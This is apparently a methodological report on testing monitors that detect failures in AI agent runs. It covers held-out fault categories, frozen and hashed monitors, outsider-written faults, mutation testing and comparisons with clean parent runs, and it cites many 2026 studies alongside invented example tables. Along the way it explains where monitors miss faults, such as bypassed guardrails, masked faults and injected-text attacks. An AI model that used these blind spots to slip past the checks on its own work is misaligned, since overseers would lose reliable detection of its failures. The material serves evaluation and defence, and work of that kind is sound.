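A detector whose features were chosen for one kind of fault can also be poor at detecting another. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, collected 660 runs of customer-service agents, of which 596 failed. In most of the failures, the agent gave up before finishing the task. A detector built to spot cycles reached an AUROC of 0.670, and one built to spot unusual sequences of steps reached 0.619. Just counting the steps gave 0.716. An agent that gives up need not repeat anything, so a cycle detector has little to detect. A detector that measured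 how far the model's internal activations lay from those in successful runs reached 0.787. None of these detectors trained on failures, yet they differed widely in how well they detected this kind.

### Leaving out one category at a time

To hold out stale data, the refund developers would do the following:

1. Remove every run with stale data from the training and tuning sets, including runs that also contain another fault.
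2. Go through the exposure record and undo every other entry for stale data.
3. Retrain the classifier, choose among its versions and set the threshold, using only healthy runs and the other four categories.
4. Score this monitor on stale-data runs and healthy runs from customer requests that appear nowhere in training.
5. Score the same runs with the full monitor, which trained on stale data from other requests.
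6. Put stale data back, remove the next category and repeat until each of the five has had its turn.

Combined faults, which step 1 warns about, are common in practice. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed agent runs and found that in 34 of them a second, causally independent fault contributed to the failure.

Step 5 provides the matched comparison. A low score on a held-out category is hard to interpret alone, since the category may be difficult even for a monitor that trained on it. The useful quantity is the difference on the same runs:

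exposure gap = detection rate of the full monitor − detection rate of the monitor that never met the category

Both monitors need thresholds that give the same false-alarm rate, which is 5% in this invented set of results.

| Category | Full monitor | Category held out | Exposure gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool timeout | 95% | 91% | 4 points |
| Malformed result | 90% | 72% | 18 points |
| Repeated call | 88% | 31% | 57 points |
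| Wrong tool | 35% | 30% | 5 points |
| Stale data | 70% | 12% | 58 points |

The monitor does badly on both wrong-tool calls and stale data when they are held out, but for different reasons. Even the full monitor misses most wrong-tool calls, so leaving the category out of training is not the main problem, and the developers probably need better features. For stale data, most of the full monitor's 70% score depends on training with that category, so the score is a poor guide to how the monitor would handle a fault that nobody had thought of. The average held-out score of 47% would hide this difference, and five categories are too few to give a precise average.

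The full monitor also has the advantage of more training data. If each of the five categories supplies 200 faulty runs, the full monitor trains on 1,000 and the held-out version on 800. The developers can remove this advantage by training the full monitor on only 800 runs, 160 from each category.

The comparison should score detection, not diagnosis. A classifier can't correctly name a category missing from its labels, but if it calls stale data a malformed result, it has still detected a fault. Open-set recognition, which classifies familiar things and rejects unfamiliar ones, allows the answer "none of the known classes". A monitor that names faults needs a similar "other fault" label.

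### Where one category ends and another begins

Developers can group faults by their cause, where they enter, or their visible symptoms. A fault that is new under one grouping may be familiar under another.

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) shows how much this can matter. It tested whether agents notice faults in their own tools. Six models ran 1,920 trials on 24 multi-step tasks in simulated settings such as travel booking and share trading. In each faulty trial, an injector made a call time out, removed a tool, rejected a call as though someone had renamed a parameter, or returned a wrong value in the right format. Another language model then read the agent's next message and judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem.

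| Fault | Error message | Trials in which the agent noticed a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout | Yes | 91.6% |
| Missing tool | Yes | 91.2% |
| Renamed parameter | Yes | 91.2% |
| Corrupted value | No | 58.8% |
| None (the call succeeded) | No | 26.8% |

Agents noticed timeouts, missing tools and renamed parameters at almost the same rate, even though these faults have different causes and call for different responses. All three produce an error message. Agents also reacted about 90% of the time when a fault-free trial happened to produce an error. They missed corrupted values far more often. Timing doesn't explain the difference, because timeouts and corrupted values both occurred at a median of step 2.

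Kraishan tested agents rather than a separate monitor, but the same thing could easily happen with a monitor. Suppose a developer trains a monitor on missing tools and renamed parameters and holds out timeouts. Timeouts are a new category by cause, but a monitor that has learned to look for error messages will still detect them. Its score will show little about how well it detects faults that produce no message. Holding out corrupted values would be a much harder test.

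When Shah and colleagues surveyed developers about their list of agent faults, one respondent suggested separating syntactic failures, which break an expected format, from semantic failures, which have the right format but the wrong content. A tester could hold out all the failures of one kind.

The choice of grouping also determines how much data is left for training. Wang and colleagues grouped their 95 failed runs both by the phase in which the main fault entered and by what it first corrupted. The most common phase was carrying out the plan, with 34 runs, so holding it out would leave 61 for training. But in 71 runs the fault first corrupted what the agent knew or believed about its task, so holding out that group would leave only 24.

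AgentChaosBench, the fault dataset of Zhang and colleagues, is convenient to divide up because its ten fault types fall into four classes based on how the fault works. The table below lists them and shows how well DeepSeek-v4-pro, the best of five models at picking the correct type first, diagnosed 25 runs of each type. The model ranked its answers from a list of the ten types plus "no fault", so three random guesses would include the right type in about 7 of 25 runs.

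| Class | Fault type | Evidence in the run | Right type among top three answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Availability | Tool failure | Error status | 24 of 25 |
| Availability | Timeout between agents | Timeout error | 23 of 25 |
| Performance | Slow tool | Long duration | 11 of 25 |
| Performance | Slow hand-over between agents | Long duration, mixed with the receiving agent's work | 7 of 25 |
| Control and routing | Repeated call | Identical calls | 2 of 25 |
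| Control and routing | Wrong tool | Different tool from the clean run | 3 of 25 |
| Control and routing | Wrong agent | Different agent from the clean run | 10 of 25 |
| Data and policy | Oversized response | Much longer output than in the clean run | 0 of 25 |
| Data and policy | Corrupted output | Different output from the clean run | 4 of 25 |
| Data and policy | Bypassed guardrail | Approval of a request that breaks the rules | 1 of 25 |

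The model also had trouble locating the fault. Its first answer named the right component in 31% of runs, and both the right component and the right fault type in 22%.

If a tester holds out only slow tools, the training data still includes slow hand-overs, which have the same injected delay. Holding out the whole performance class avoids this overlap but reduces the number of rotations from ten to four. The classes are also a poor guide to difficulty. Zhang and colleagues found that difficulty depended more on whether a model could read the evidence directly or needed to know what should have happened instead. This suggests grouping the ten types by that distinction, with those that show up as error messages, long delays or repeated calls in one group and the rest in the other.

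Every model had the names of all ten fault types, so these results are not a held-out-ontology test. They do show why the matched comparison matters. The models usually answered "no fault" when a guardrail had been bypassed, even though "bypassed guardrail" was on the list. If a trained monitor missed bypassed guardrails after its developers had held them out, the misses might also have nothing to do with novelty.

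### How finely to divide the faults

The size of the categories can change the result as much as how they are drawn. *ProbeAgent* divides its 264 "incomplete" failures into 163 finer groups, which average fewer than two failures each, and the largest has only 11. Holding out the whole "incomplete" category removes more than a quarter of the 961 failures, including cases where an agent planned an action but never carried it out, or kept researching and never wrote the file. A tester who holds out just one of the finer groups might remove a single failure and leave hundreds of related ones in training.

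How fine the groups are also depends on a setting. *ProbeAgent* links failures that have similar causes, then splits any group whose members are not clearly more similar to each other than to failures outside it. With one setting of this rule, the 961 failures formed 505 groups. Without the rule, they formed 23, one of which contained 650 failures. The coarser grouping also produced less accurate descriptions. When these were used to classify failures that had been set aside, agreement with a judge model was 78.0%, compared with 91.8% for the finer grouping. But an accurate grouping can still be too fine for this test, because a failure almost identical to a held-out one can fall in a different group and remain in the training data.

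Small categories can therefore make an easy test look demanding. *Exposure Is Not Commitment* (2026) tested monitors that use a model's internal states to detect attacks hidden in the text an agent reads. Its 200 recorded runs contained two attack templates. Monitors trained on one template reached an AUROC of 0.995 to 1.000 on the other. This is nearly perfect detection of an unseen category only if each template counts as its own category. Both templates plant instructions in the same place for the same purpose, so it is at least as reasonable to treat them as two settings of one category. The paper also cautions that the scores may reflect regularities in how the benchmark was built.

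Testing at two levels helps. The refund developers could first hold out all stale data, and then hold out only outdated refund policies while leaving outdated order records in training. If the monitor detects outdated policies only in the second test, it can apply what it learned from outdated order records to outdated policies, but it needs some examples of stale data in training.

### Results from leaving categories out

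Felicia and colleagues tested two agent monitors, a language-model judge and a guardrail made of text patterns, by holding out each of the six categories of harmful behaviour in their benchmark in turn. For the judge, they removed the held-out category's examples from the prompt. Among the harmful runs that each monitor flagged, they measured the share in which the first alarm came at the harmful step or within three steps after it. The judge's share was 0.59 over all categories and averaged 0.57 when a category was held out. The guardrail's figures were 0.26 and 0.19.

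The judge's small drop is encouraging but weak evidence that exposure made little difference. The timing score leaves out runs the monitor never flagged, so a judge that missed most runs in a new category could still score well. The prompt normally included a description of the categories as well as the examples, and the researchers mention removing only the examples. They also compared each held-out category with the average for all six, instead of with the full judge's score on that category. Supply-chain attacks scored 0.55 against an average of 0.59, which could simply mean they are harder to catch in time.

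The guardrail's figures have another problem. Its patterns involve no training, and the researchers don't describe removing any of them. Yet all six categories scored below the overall figure of 0.26, which could not happen if the patterns and the test runs stayed the same, because the six categories together make up the whole set. Something other than exposure must have differed between the two sets of figures.

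A robotics experiment in *World Models Dream of Success* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives results for each category separately. The researchers studied world models, which predict what will happen if a robot takes a given series of actions. Released models often predicted success for actions that failed. To correct this, the researchers altered successful demonstrations in six ways, such as weakening the robot's grip or tilting its wrist, and ran each altered version to see whether it failed. They then retrained a model on the results.

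In a further test, they left one type of alteration out of this added training data and counted how often the model still predicted success for failures of that type. They did this for five types, retraining two models for each. The table shows their percentages as counts, with the two groups of failures they used added together.

| Held-out type | Failures tested | Released model predicted success | Two retrained models predicted success |
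|---|---|---|---|
| Slipping while carrying | 7 | 2 | 1 and 1 |
| Shaking on contact | 32 | 23 | 18 and 20 |
| Weak grip | 56 | 40 | 20 and 16 |
| Early release | 67 | 48 | 22 and 27 |
| Tilted wrist | 57 | 39 | 41 and 41 |

Retraining on other types roughly halved the errors for weak grip and early release but did not help with a tilted wrist. This may be because a weak grip and an early release both tend to end with the robot losing the object, so training on one may help with the other. However, the counts are small, with between 1 and 36 failures of each type in each group, and results sometimes differed between groups. For a tilted wrist, predictions improved slightly in one group and got worse in the other.

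The test scored only failures, so a model that had come to predict failure more often in all cases would also score better. Xu and colleagues saw some of this effect in a model trained on all six types. When the tilted wrist had done no harm, that model wrongly predicted failure in 68.4% of cases, up from 35.0% for a model retrained without the altered demonstrations. The test also has the problem of shared parents, because other altered versions of the same demonstrations could remain in training.

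There is no matched comparison by type for these failures, but scores on a separate set of runs suggest what one might show. In those runs, training on all six types raised the AUROC for a tilted wrist from 0.41 to 0.72, so exposure seems to matter for that type. For shaking on contact, the AUROC was 0.52 without the added training and 0.51 with it. The model could not distinguish failures from successes even after training on examples of shaking, so the weak result when the researchers held that type out is probably not due to lack of exposure.

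### Grading how new a category is

No held-out category is ever wholly new. Different faults often produce the same error messages, and a judge's underlying model was probably trained on text about most kinds of software fault. The label "held out" is therefore too crude. It is more informative to grade each held-out category's cause, its symptom and the evidence needed to detect it separately, as familiar if the monitor was already exposed to it in another category and new if it was not.

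The refund monitor trained on timeouts, malformed results, repeated calls, wrong tools and stale data. Three further fault categories might be graded like this.

| Held-out category | Cause | Symptom | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shop withdraws the refund tool | New | Familiar: an error message, as in a timeout | Familiar: the status of one call |
| Order lookup returns another customer's record | New | Familiar: a valid-looking record with the wrong content, as in stale data | New: the record compared with the customer's message |
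| The agent loses the order number midway | New | New: a later call with an invented number | New: the agent's later calls compared with its earlier ones |

These grades involve judgement, so two people should assign them separately, before anyone sees the monitor's scores. A plain text search can support the grade for symptoms. If searching for error messages catches the withdrawn refund tool as often as the monitor does, those messages are enough to explain the monitor's success on that category. Naagarajan and Streif ran a similar check because many of their failed runs ended with the agent openly handing the task to a person. A search for phrases typical of giving up reached an AUROC of only 0.594, so those phrases alone could not explain their detector's performance.

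The evidence needed to detect a fault should be graded separately, because exposure to similar faults can't make up for evidence the monitor doesn't receive. Zhang and colleagues repeated their diagnosis test with a fault-free run of the same input beside each faulty one. For one model, Qwen3-14B, this raised the share of cases with the right fault type among the top three answers by 55 percentage points for oversized responses and 35 points for slow tools. It didn't help with bypassed guardrails, because both runs contained an approval and nothing in either showed that one of the approvals was wrong. A monitor would need the guardrail's rules to detect that fault, however many examples it had trained on.

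The developers can then publish each score next to its grade. In an invented example, a monitor detects 88% of faults from the withdrawn refund tool, which have a new cause but a familiar symptom and familiar evidence, and 20% of faults from the lost order number, which are new in all three respects. Readers can see that the monitor detects faults with new causes when the symptom and evidence are familiar, and that they shouldn't expect 88% detection of less familiar faults. Even with grades, rotating through the developers' list tests only faults they were able to think of, which is a reason to have outsiders write some of the test faults.

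## Freezing the monitor and testing it on faults written by outsiders

Rotation withholds each of the refund developers' five fault categories from the monitor, but the developers still know all five. They also wrote the injector and decided what the log records. A fault written by an outsider can be new to both the monitor and the developers. If it is of a new kind and arrives after the monitor is finished, the exposure record will also contain nothing for the developers to undo.

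*Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) studies gates, which are checks that decide whether an agent has really finished a task. The paper calls it circular to test a gate on defects that the gate's own author wrote.

One of their own gates, meant to catch invented legal citations, searched each document for citations to a list of known law reports and checked the ones it found. It passed a document citing the invented case Smith v. Jones, 500 F.3d 100, because F.3d was not on the list and the search missed the citation. A developer who tested the gate with wrong page numbers in familiar reports would have seen it work, but an outsider inventing a case would have no reason to cite only reports on the list.

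A test with outside authors has six steps:

1. Freeze the monitor and publish a hash of it.
2. Give the fault authors a written brief.
3. Keep a copy of everything they saw.
4. Admit or reject each fault by a rule written before any faults arrive.
5. Run the monitor once on the admitted faults and on healthy runs.
6. Publish every miss.

### Freezing and hashing

Freezing means nothing that affects the monitor's verdicts changes until the test is over. For the refund classifier, this covers the weights, the threshold and the code that turns a run into features. For a language-model judge, it covers the prompt, the sampling settings and the exact version of the model. The developers then compute a hash, a short string calculated from the files' contents. Changing a single character in any file gives a different hash, so anyone who later receives the files can check that nothing has changed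 since the freeze.

*EnvOS* (Kadu, Gopal and colleagues, 2026), a framework for testing computer-use agents in software that changes while they work, automated the check. The researchers hashed 29 paths in their code repository and other components, and their test program will not start if the live files no longer match the hashes. They could record only the name of the agent's model because a provider hosts it. A judge that runs on a hosted model has the same weakness, since the provider could change the model without changing its name.

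A hash also doesn't show when the developers wrote the files, so they should deposit it somewhere that records the date and that they can't edit. In *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?*, Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang (2026) built a checker that tests whether the simulated tools in agent benchmarks match their documentation. They committed a written plan before each experiment, but they started their version history after most of the design work, so they don't claim that the plans came before the decisions they were meant to settle. The history does show that they froze the checker before they scored the first injected fault.

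### Briefing the fault authors

The outsiders need to know enough to write faults that could happen, but not so much that they tailor the faults to the monitor. The refund developers could give the outsiders a description of the agent and its tools, some healthy runs and the developers' definition of a failure, such as refunding the wrong person. The developers would withhold the five categories, the monitor's features and all earlier scores.

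Keeping a copy of the brief lets others judge how little the fault writers knew about the monitor. Bhardwaj and colleagues had five language-model agents write defective work after seeing only a task's stated purpose and an acceptable piece of work. For each defect, the researchers stored a hash of exactly what the agent had seen. An automated test recomputes the hash and fails if someone later adds the gate's code to the brief.

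They also generated defects with a program, which let them enforce some of the blindness in code. Another automated test checks the generator's source and rejects it if any part imports a gate, opens a gate's source file, treats a particular task differently by name or runs another program. This blocks the ordinary ways that knowledge of the gates could get into the generator, but the same people wrote both, and the test can't stop them from using what they remember.

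Outsiders should write unusual healthy runs as well as faults. When Bhardwaj and colleagues examined their gates by hand, they found four that accepted bad work and two that rejected good work. The documentation already described three of the four wrong acceptances but neither of the wrong rejections. Six cases are too few to estimate a rate, but their explanation is plausible: developers writing a rule think about the bad cases it might miss but don't imagine the legitimate cases it will wrongly reject.

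### Admitting faults before the monitor scores them

Some of the submitted faults will be unusable. The refund developers might admit a fault only if it fired, the run differs from its clean parent, two people agree that the run is faulty, and nobody has already submitted the same fault. They have to apply this rule before anyone sees the monitor's verdicts. Suppose the monitor catches 12 of 20 faults, or 60%. If the developers then discard five of the eight misses as unrealistic, the detection rate rises to 12 of 15, or 80%, though the monitor is no better.

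Bhardwaj and colleagues point out that if a tester discards every fault the monitor misses, on the grounds that it made no difference, the measured miss rate is zero however bad the monitor is. They therefore set each label when they choose the edit that creates the defect, before any gate has run. This prevents the monitor's behaviour from affecting which faults are kept, but labels can still be wrong, and they found one that was.

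The rule also has to cover runs on which the monitor returns no verdict. In an early round, Bhardwaj and colleagues' gates reported that they were unable to run on 84 of 233 altered pieces of work. The calculation left out these cases, which were the hard ones, so the rate of wrong acceptances looked perfect. A tester can count such cases as misses or report them separately, but should decide which beforehand.

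The developers run the monitor only once, so they cannot pick the best of several results. They then publish each missed fault with its run so readers can judge how serious the misses are.

### Mutation testing and how a fault escapes

Software engineers have long checked their tests in a similar way, called mutation testing. They change one thing in a copy of a working program and run the tests on this "mutant". If at least one test fails, the tests have "killed" the mutant, and otherwise it survives. Some changes don't affect what the program does, so no test could kill those mutants, and engineers normally remove them before calculating the share killed.

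A test can detect a fault only if it reaches the altered code, that code makes the program's internal state differ from the correct one (infects it), and the difference propagates to something the test examines. Suppose the refund program allows refunds up to and including day 30, and a mutant allows them only up to day 29. A test in which the customer gives no order number ends before the date check, so it never reaches the change. A test with a ten-day-old order reaches it, but both versions allow the refund, so their states don't differ. A 30-day-old order makes them differ, but if the test checks only that the customer received some reply, the difference doesn't propagate to what the test examines, and the mutant survives.

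### Five of ten outsider faults

Xu and Tao used mutants to test the checks for their agent chat interface. The checks cover the part of the interface that rebuilds the visible conversation from events that may arrive late, twice or out of order. They began with the usual validation, running the checks on one program believed correct and one believed broken. The correct program passed all eleven checks. The broken one, which had six kinds of defect built in, failed eight, and one other check could not run on it.

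They then made a mutant with only one of those defects, a failure to recognise repeated events by their identifiers. It passed all eleven checks, including two written for repeated events. In the test inputs, each repeated event carried a sequence number, and the program discards any event whose number is not higher than the last one it processed, so this safeguard hid the missing one. The inputs also repeated an event that creates a message under a fixed identifier, and writing the same message twice has the same result as writing it once. To avoid both problems, Xu and Tao added a twelfth check, which repeats an event that has no sequence number and adds text to a message.

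Catching that mutant with a check written to catch it would have proved little, so Xu and Tao froze the twelve checks and recorded their hash before obtaining ten new single-change faults from a critical reader of their manuscript. The reader had the description of the system and the titles of the checks, but had neither designed nor seen the test inputs. Xu and Tao implemented all ten faults and ran the checks once on each, catching five. The correct program still passed all twelve checks, so they had not simply become stricter about everything.

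To find out why five faults went undetected, they replayed every test input on the correct program and on each mutant, and compared the internal state and the visible conversation after every step.

| Missed fault | Why the checks missed it | Input that later caught it |
|---|---|---|
| The program ignores upper and lower case when it compares session identifiers | Never activated: the identifiers in the tests differed by more than case | Two identifiers that differ only in case |
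| An update with an equal version number can undo a finished status | Never activated: the test used a lower version number | An update with an equal version number |
| An acknowledgement overwrites a more detailed status | Never activated: no acknowledgement arrived after the event it acknowledged | A late acknowledgement |
| The program recognises repeats only of message events | Masked: its record of past events was wrong, but no test repeated another kind of event | A repeated status event |
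| The program remembers only the latest event | Masked: its memory was wrong, but no test repeated an event after a different one | An event repeated after another event |

In the "never activated" cases, the altered code ran but the internal state stayed correct, so stricter pass conditions on the same inputs would not have caught the faults. The two masked faults corrupted the internal state, but no check examined the corrupted part. A developer could catch those with either a new input or a check that reads more of the internal state. A count of five misses doesn't distinguish these cases, which need different repairs.

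Xu and Tao chose new inputs for all five missed faults. They listed seven ways in which inputs can vary, found that their tests didn't cover five of them, and recorded which missed fault they expected each gap to explain. They then wrote one input per gap without looking at the mutants' code and reused the existing pass conditions. Each new input caught the fault they had predicted, and one also caught a second. The correct program passed all seventeen checks.

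They call this a repair result, not a second held-out estimate, because they had identified the gaps from the same five faults. The correct predictions are good evidence for their diagnosis, but do not show that seventeen checks would catch ten out of ten new faults. For example, a program that remembers only the latest two events would probably escape the new check for repeated events, because the check puts only one other event between the original and its repeat.

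The outsider's faults also showed that having at least one check in every category is weak evidence that the suite detects faults of every category. Xu and Tao had designed five mutants alongside their categories of checks, and each mutant failed only in the matching category. But one of the outsider's faults, which concerned repeated events, failed only a check from a different category, which tests whether different orders of arrival lead to the same conversation.

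### Activation and masking in an agent run

A suite like this one includes its own test inputs, so a fault that none of them activates is a gap in the suite. A monitor can only read the agent runs it is given, so its misses must be counted differently.

Suppose an outsider makes the order-lookup tool return yesterday's record. If the order has not changed since yesterday, the run is identical to its clean parent, so no monitor could flag it correctly and the admission rule should remove it. If the order has changed but the log stores only the tool's name and status, the fault is masked. Retraining the monitor won't help, and the developers need to log more. A missed fault is a failure of the monitor only if the log contains the evidence. Comparing each faulty run with its clean parent, first in the agent's full state and then in the log, distinguishes these three cases.

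Most of the misses in a test can come from faults that never change the tool's behaviour during the test. Bellibatlu and colleagues injected 51 faults from their six known classes into real benchmark tools, and their checker missed 33. The checker had a rule covering 29 of those 33, but none of the test calls made the tool behave differently. Some of these faults may have been harmless, and others may have needed a call that the checker never made.

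In a small practice domain, they also used a mutation program that ignored the six classes. It produced 229 cases that changed behaviour, and 225 of them escaped detection. In 119 of these, no rule covered the change. In another 86, a rule covered it but the test calls never reached the state that would reveal it, and in the remaining 20 the checker crashed. They think this escape rate is, if anything, too pessimistic, but the breakdown is still useful because writing more rules would have addressed only the 119.

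### Scores on faults that guided a repair

Bhardwaj and colleagues show that a score can be misleading when it is measured on the same faults that guided repairs. Their generated defects exposed 47 errors in gates that had already passed review and shipped. After repairs, the gates accepted none of the same 171 generated defects, which puts the 95% upper bound on the true acceptance rate at 2.2%. They then froze the gates and applied a new family of edits. The gates wrongly accepted 14 of 60 new defects, or 23.3%, with a 95% interval from 14.4% to 35.4%.

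The new rate is about ten times the earlier upper bound. The two are consistent because the bound accounts only for chance in drawing more defects of the same kind, not for a change in kind. Bhardwaj and colleagues describe the earlier zero as saturation, meaning that the old edits could no longer reveal errors in the gates, even though errors remained. They don't say that an outsider wrote the new edits, so the result mainly shows the value of testing with new faults after a freeze.

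*GameEngineBench* (La, Jo and colleagues, 2026) uses hidden test suites to grade the video game code that coding agents write. To measure how well the suites catch bugs, La, Jo and colleagues made 567 mutants of correct solutions, and the tests rejected 550 of them (97.0%). They rightly call this figure an upper bound on the detection rate for new bugs, because they had used the same mutants to find and fix weak tests. Most of the 17 remaining mutants passed because a pass condition or a test input did not distinguish them from the correct solution.

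A monitor's score on faults it has been patched to catch can be far higher than its detection rate on new faults. In an invented example, a monitor catches 60 of 100 faults, and its developers write specific patches for 37 of the 40 it missed, which raises its score to 97%. If the patches work only on those exact faults, the monitor still catches about 60% of new ones. If they work on every similar fault, the rate on new faults may be close to 97%. The score after patching is the same in both cases, so the developers have to test the monitor on new faults to find out which case applies.

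La and colleagues did collect new material for their main experiment. They had revised some tests and instructions after seeing early agent submissions. Once the suites were frozen, they had all eleven agent set-ups attempt all 110 tasks again and graded only the new submissions. The 97.0% figure could be checked in the same way, by measuring the suites on a new set of mutants.

### Faults written without sight of the rules

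Schweidtmann (2026), in *ChemE-as-Code*, compared faults written with and without knowledge of a system's checks. In this system, AI agents design a chemical plant as a set of linked files, and 466 rules check the files for errors and inconsistencies. The rules check the agents' work rather than a log of their steps, but the problem of finding unfamiliar faults is the same.

Someone who knew the rules wrote the first 19 faults to trigger them, and each fault triggered its intended rule. A separate agent session then wrote 12 more using a copy of the plant files that left out the checks, the agents' instructions and the design reviews. Schweidtmann counted a fault as identified only if a new message named the faulty condition itself.

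| Outcome | Faults | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Identified | 4 of 12 | A mistyped valve label; one vessel placed on top of another |
| Only a generic change signal | 5 of 12 | A relief valve set above its vessel's design pressure; plain carbon steel chosen for a very cold drum |
| Nothing | 3 of 12 | A valve that opens when it fails; a product delivered above its boiling point |

A generic change signal shows only that a file has changed or that a result is out of date. A correct edit also triggers it, so it doesn't distinguish a faulty design from a sound one. Counting these signals as detections would raise the score from 4 of 12 to 9 of 12. That difference is a good reason to define a detection before the run and to have someone other than the developer apply the definition. In this test, Schweidtmann interpreted the messages. One of the four identified faults produced only an informational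 message, which would not have stopped anyone from accepting the change.

The blinding was also imperfect, because the design log and some generated files still contained rule names, which could have steered the fault writer towards the rules or away from them. The writer was an instance of the model that had designed the plant, so it may also have shared the designer's blind spots.

### Degrees of blindness

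Outsiders who write faults may know a lot or a little about the monitor. Kadu and colleagues ran three tests in which this knowledge differed. Their software checks whether the record of an agent's test episode is sound enough to count. For each test, a language model designed sound records as controls and corrupted records, for example ones with times altered so that a change appears to have happened too early.

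| Test | What the case designer saw | Corrupted records caught | Corrupted records accepted as clean | Sound records rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed | The whole code repository | 15 of 18 | 3 of 18 | 0 of 10 |
| Rule-only | Extracts from the rules and the data format | 24 of 26 | 0 of 26 | 0 of 10 |
| External | The rules, the data format and 15 records | 25 of 39 | 12 of 39 | 3 of 16 |

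A sealed test is hidden from whoever builds the monitor, so they can't tune the monitor to it. If the test is also blind, whoever writes the faults can't see the monitor and so can't shape the faults around it. The first test was sealed, because the agents that built the software had not seen the cases. It was not blind, as Kadu and colleagues say, because the model that wrote the cases could read all of the software's code.

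In the rule-only test, only the design of the cases was blind. A fresh chat session specified 56 cases, the developers built them, and a second session checked whether the built cases matched the specifications. The developers admitted 36 of them and ran them once. In the external test, another company's model designed the cases and wrote the program that produced them, and the developers ran that program without reading it.

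The software did worst on the external test, where the developers had the smallest role. But the three tests contain different cases, so blindness may not be the reason. The rule-only test barely covered one of the two workflows, and the external test's cases for each workflow were all built from a single record. The developers also dispute 19 of the external test's expected verdicts. They published the original scores alongside the disputes, which is better than removing the disputed cases after seeing the results. The sealed test was harder than the rule-only test despite being less blind, perhaps because an author who can read the code can target its weak points.

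Bellibatlu and colleagues stated what they already knew about each tool. They committed to a list of twelve unaudited benchmark tools, one of which they already suspected of having a defect. Among the other eleven, the checker found one new defect, in a calendar tool that still shows cancelled events despite a stated guarantee that they will no longer appear.

They also disclosed that they had frozen the checker twice. After the first freeze, they found that it could not return a verdict for two of its six defect classes and had never run 17 of the 19 tool specifications for one benchmark. They fixed both problems and froze the checker again before scoring any of the results they report. They then left known errors in place, including one that made three of the twelve tools untestable, because fixing those errors would have required a third freeze.

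This is a reasonable way to handle a broken test. A second freeze does little harm if it comes before the scored run and readers know about it. If the developers had not disclosed it, nobody could have distinguished the repair from tuning. The refund developers can lower the risk by rehearsing the whole procedure on a few throwaway faults before freezing anything.

### Challenge scores and spent test sets

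Xu and Tao call 5 out of 10 a challenge-set score, not an estimate of the detection rate in use, because their reader was looking for faults that the checks might miss. Even a random sample of ten faults would be too small for a precise estimate, since 5 out of 10 would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 24% to 76%.

The monitor's detection rate in use depends on how common each kind of fault is. Suppose the refund monitor always catches five of an outsider's ten kinds of fault and never catches the other five. If the first five cause 90% of the agent's real failures, the monitor detects 90% of those failures. If they cause 20%, it detects 20%. The challenge score is 50% in both cases. Checking whether the outsider's faults resemble real ones requires natural failures. The challenge does show that particular faults get past the monitor, so the list of misses is often more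 useful than the score.

Once the developers use that list to repair the monitor, or use the results to move the threshold or choose between two versions, they need new faults to estimate how well the monitor detects faults that were not used to develop it. They can still rerun the old faults to check that a later change has not broken something that used to work.

Developers therefore benefit from commissioning more faults than one test needs. The refund developers could ask for 40, group those that share an idea, and randomly assign whole groups to two halves of about 20. They would then run the frozen monitor on the first half, study the misses, repair the monitor, freeze it under a new hash, and only then open the second half. If the repaired monitor catches 19 of the first 20 but only 11 of the second, most of the repairs were probably specific to the faults that prompted them. A further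 round needs new authors as well as new faults, and Xu and Tao suggest using someone who has not seen the faults that survived the first round.

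## Checking that the monitor detects the fault and not the injection

Even when an outsider writes a new kind of fault, the refund developers' injector usually inserts it. Suppose the injector adds a space after each colon when it rewrites a tool's result, and the real tools never do. A classifier trained on four fault categories can learn to flag any run with that space. It then flags runs from the held-out fifth category too, and seems to have detected a kind of fault it wasn't trained on. Rotating the categories, freezing the monitor or blinding the fault authors can't expose this, because the same program inserted every fault.

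Injectors can leave other traces. A replayed tool may answer in two milliseconds when the live one takes 300. An injector may change the price in one step while a later step, copied from the recording, still contains the old price. Similarly, a classifier trained on Liu and colleagues' data could learn to recognise the style of the language model that finished their altered runs.

A monitor can also score well without any such trace, simply by flagging most runs whatever they contain. The two problems need different controls.

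### Comparing each faulty run with its clean parent

Clean parents expose a monitor that flags too much. The tester scores each faulty run and its clean parent, then subtracts:

paired discrimination = flag rate on faulty runs − flag rate on their clean parents

A monitor that flags everything scores zero, and so does one that flags nothing. A perfect monitor scores 1.

*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) used this measure to test language-model judges on a simulated support desk that handles refunds. A fixed script produced 100 correct runs, and an injector made 300 faulty ones by changing one step at a time, 50 for each of six fault types. One judge, a 14-billion-parameter model, read only the customer's request and the agent's final reply.

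Two of the fault types changed the reply. In one, the agent stopped early and sent a holding message. In the other, the injector added an invented promise, such as a courier collection that nobody had arranged. The judge flagged all 50 early stops and 25 of the 50 invented promises. For each fault type, it also flagged 17 of the 50 clean parents.

Early stop: 50/50 − 17/50 = 1.00 − 0.34 = 0.66

Invented promise: 25/50 − 17/50 = 0.50 − 0.34 = 0.16

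Half the invented promises got a flag, but about a third of the runs would have got one anyway.

The other four fault types did not change the reply. In these, the agent looked up the order again instead of the refund policy, asked for the policy of an invented product, refunded without checking eligibility, or refunded the wrong amount. The judge's detection rate on these types ranged from 34% to 76%, although its input was identical to the clean run's. So it could not have detected any of these faults, and its paired discrimination was zero on all four.

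The detection rates of 34% to 76% came from how the judge treated clean replies. It flagged 23 of the 34 clean runs that ended in a refund, but none of the 50 in which the agent passed the case to a person because the refund window had expired, the item was non-refundable or the order belonged to someone else. The injector could place two of the fault types only in runs where a refund was due, and those two types had the highest detection rates. When Mohammadi repeated the test with the same model and prompt on newer serving software, the detection rates fell to between 20% and 26%, and paired discrimination was still zero.

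When the same model received the whole run and an instruction to check each step, it flagged all 200 faults of these four types and none of the 100 clean runs, for a paired discrimination of 1.00. With only 100 clean runs, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 3.6%. In a follow-up, the model received every step but had to judge only the reply, and its paired discrimination fell to 0.69, so the instruction mattered as well as the extra evidence.

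Even when it checked each step, the judge caught only 9 of the 50 invented promises in the replies. Eight of those were the same sentence, which offered a voucher as an apology and was flagged every time it appeared. The other three invented sentences appeared in 42 runs combined, and the judge caught only one instance. The 50 faults therefore amount to four test cases, and the overall detection rate for this type depends largely on how often the voucher sentence appeared.

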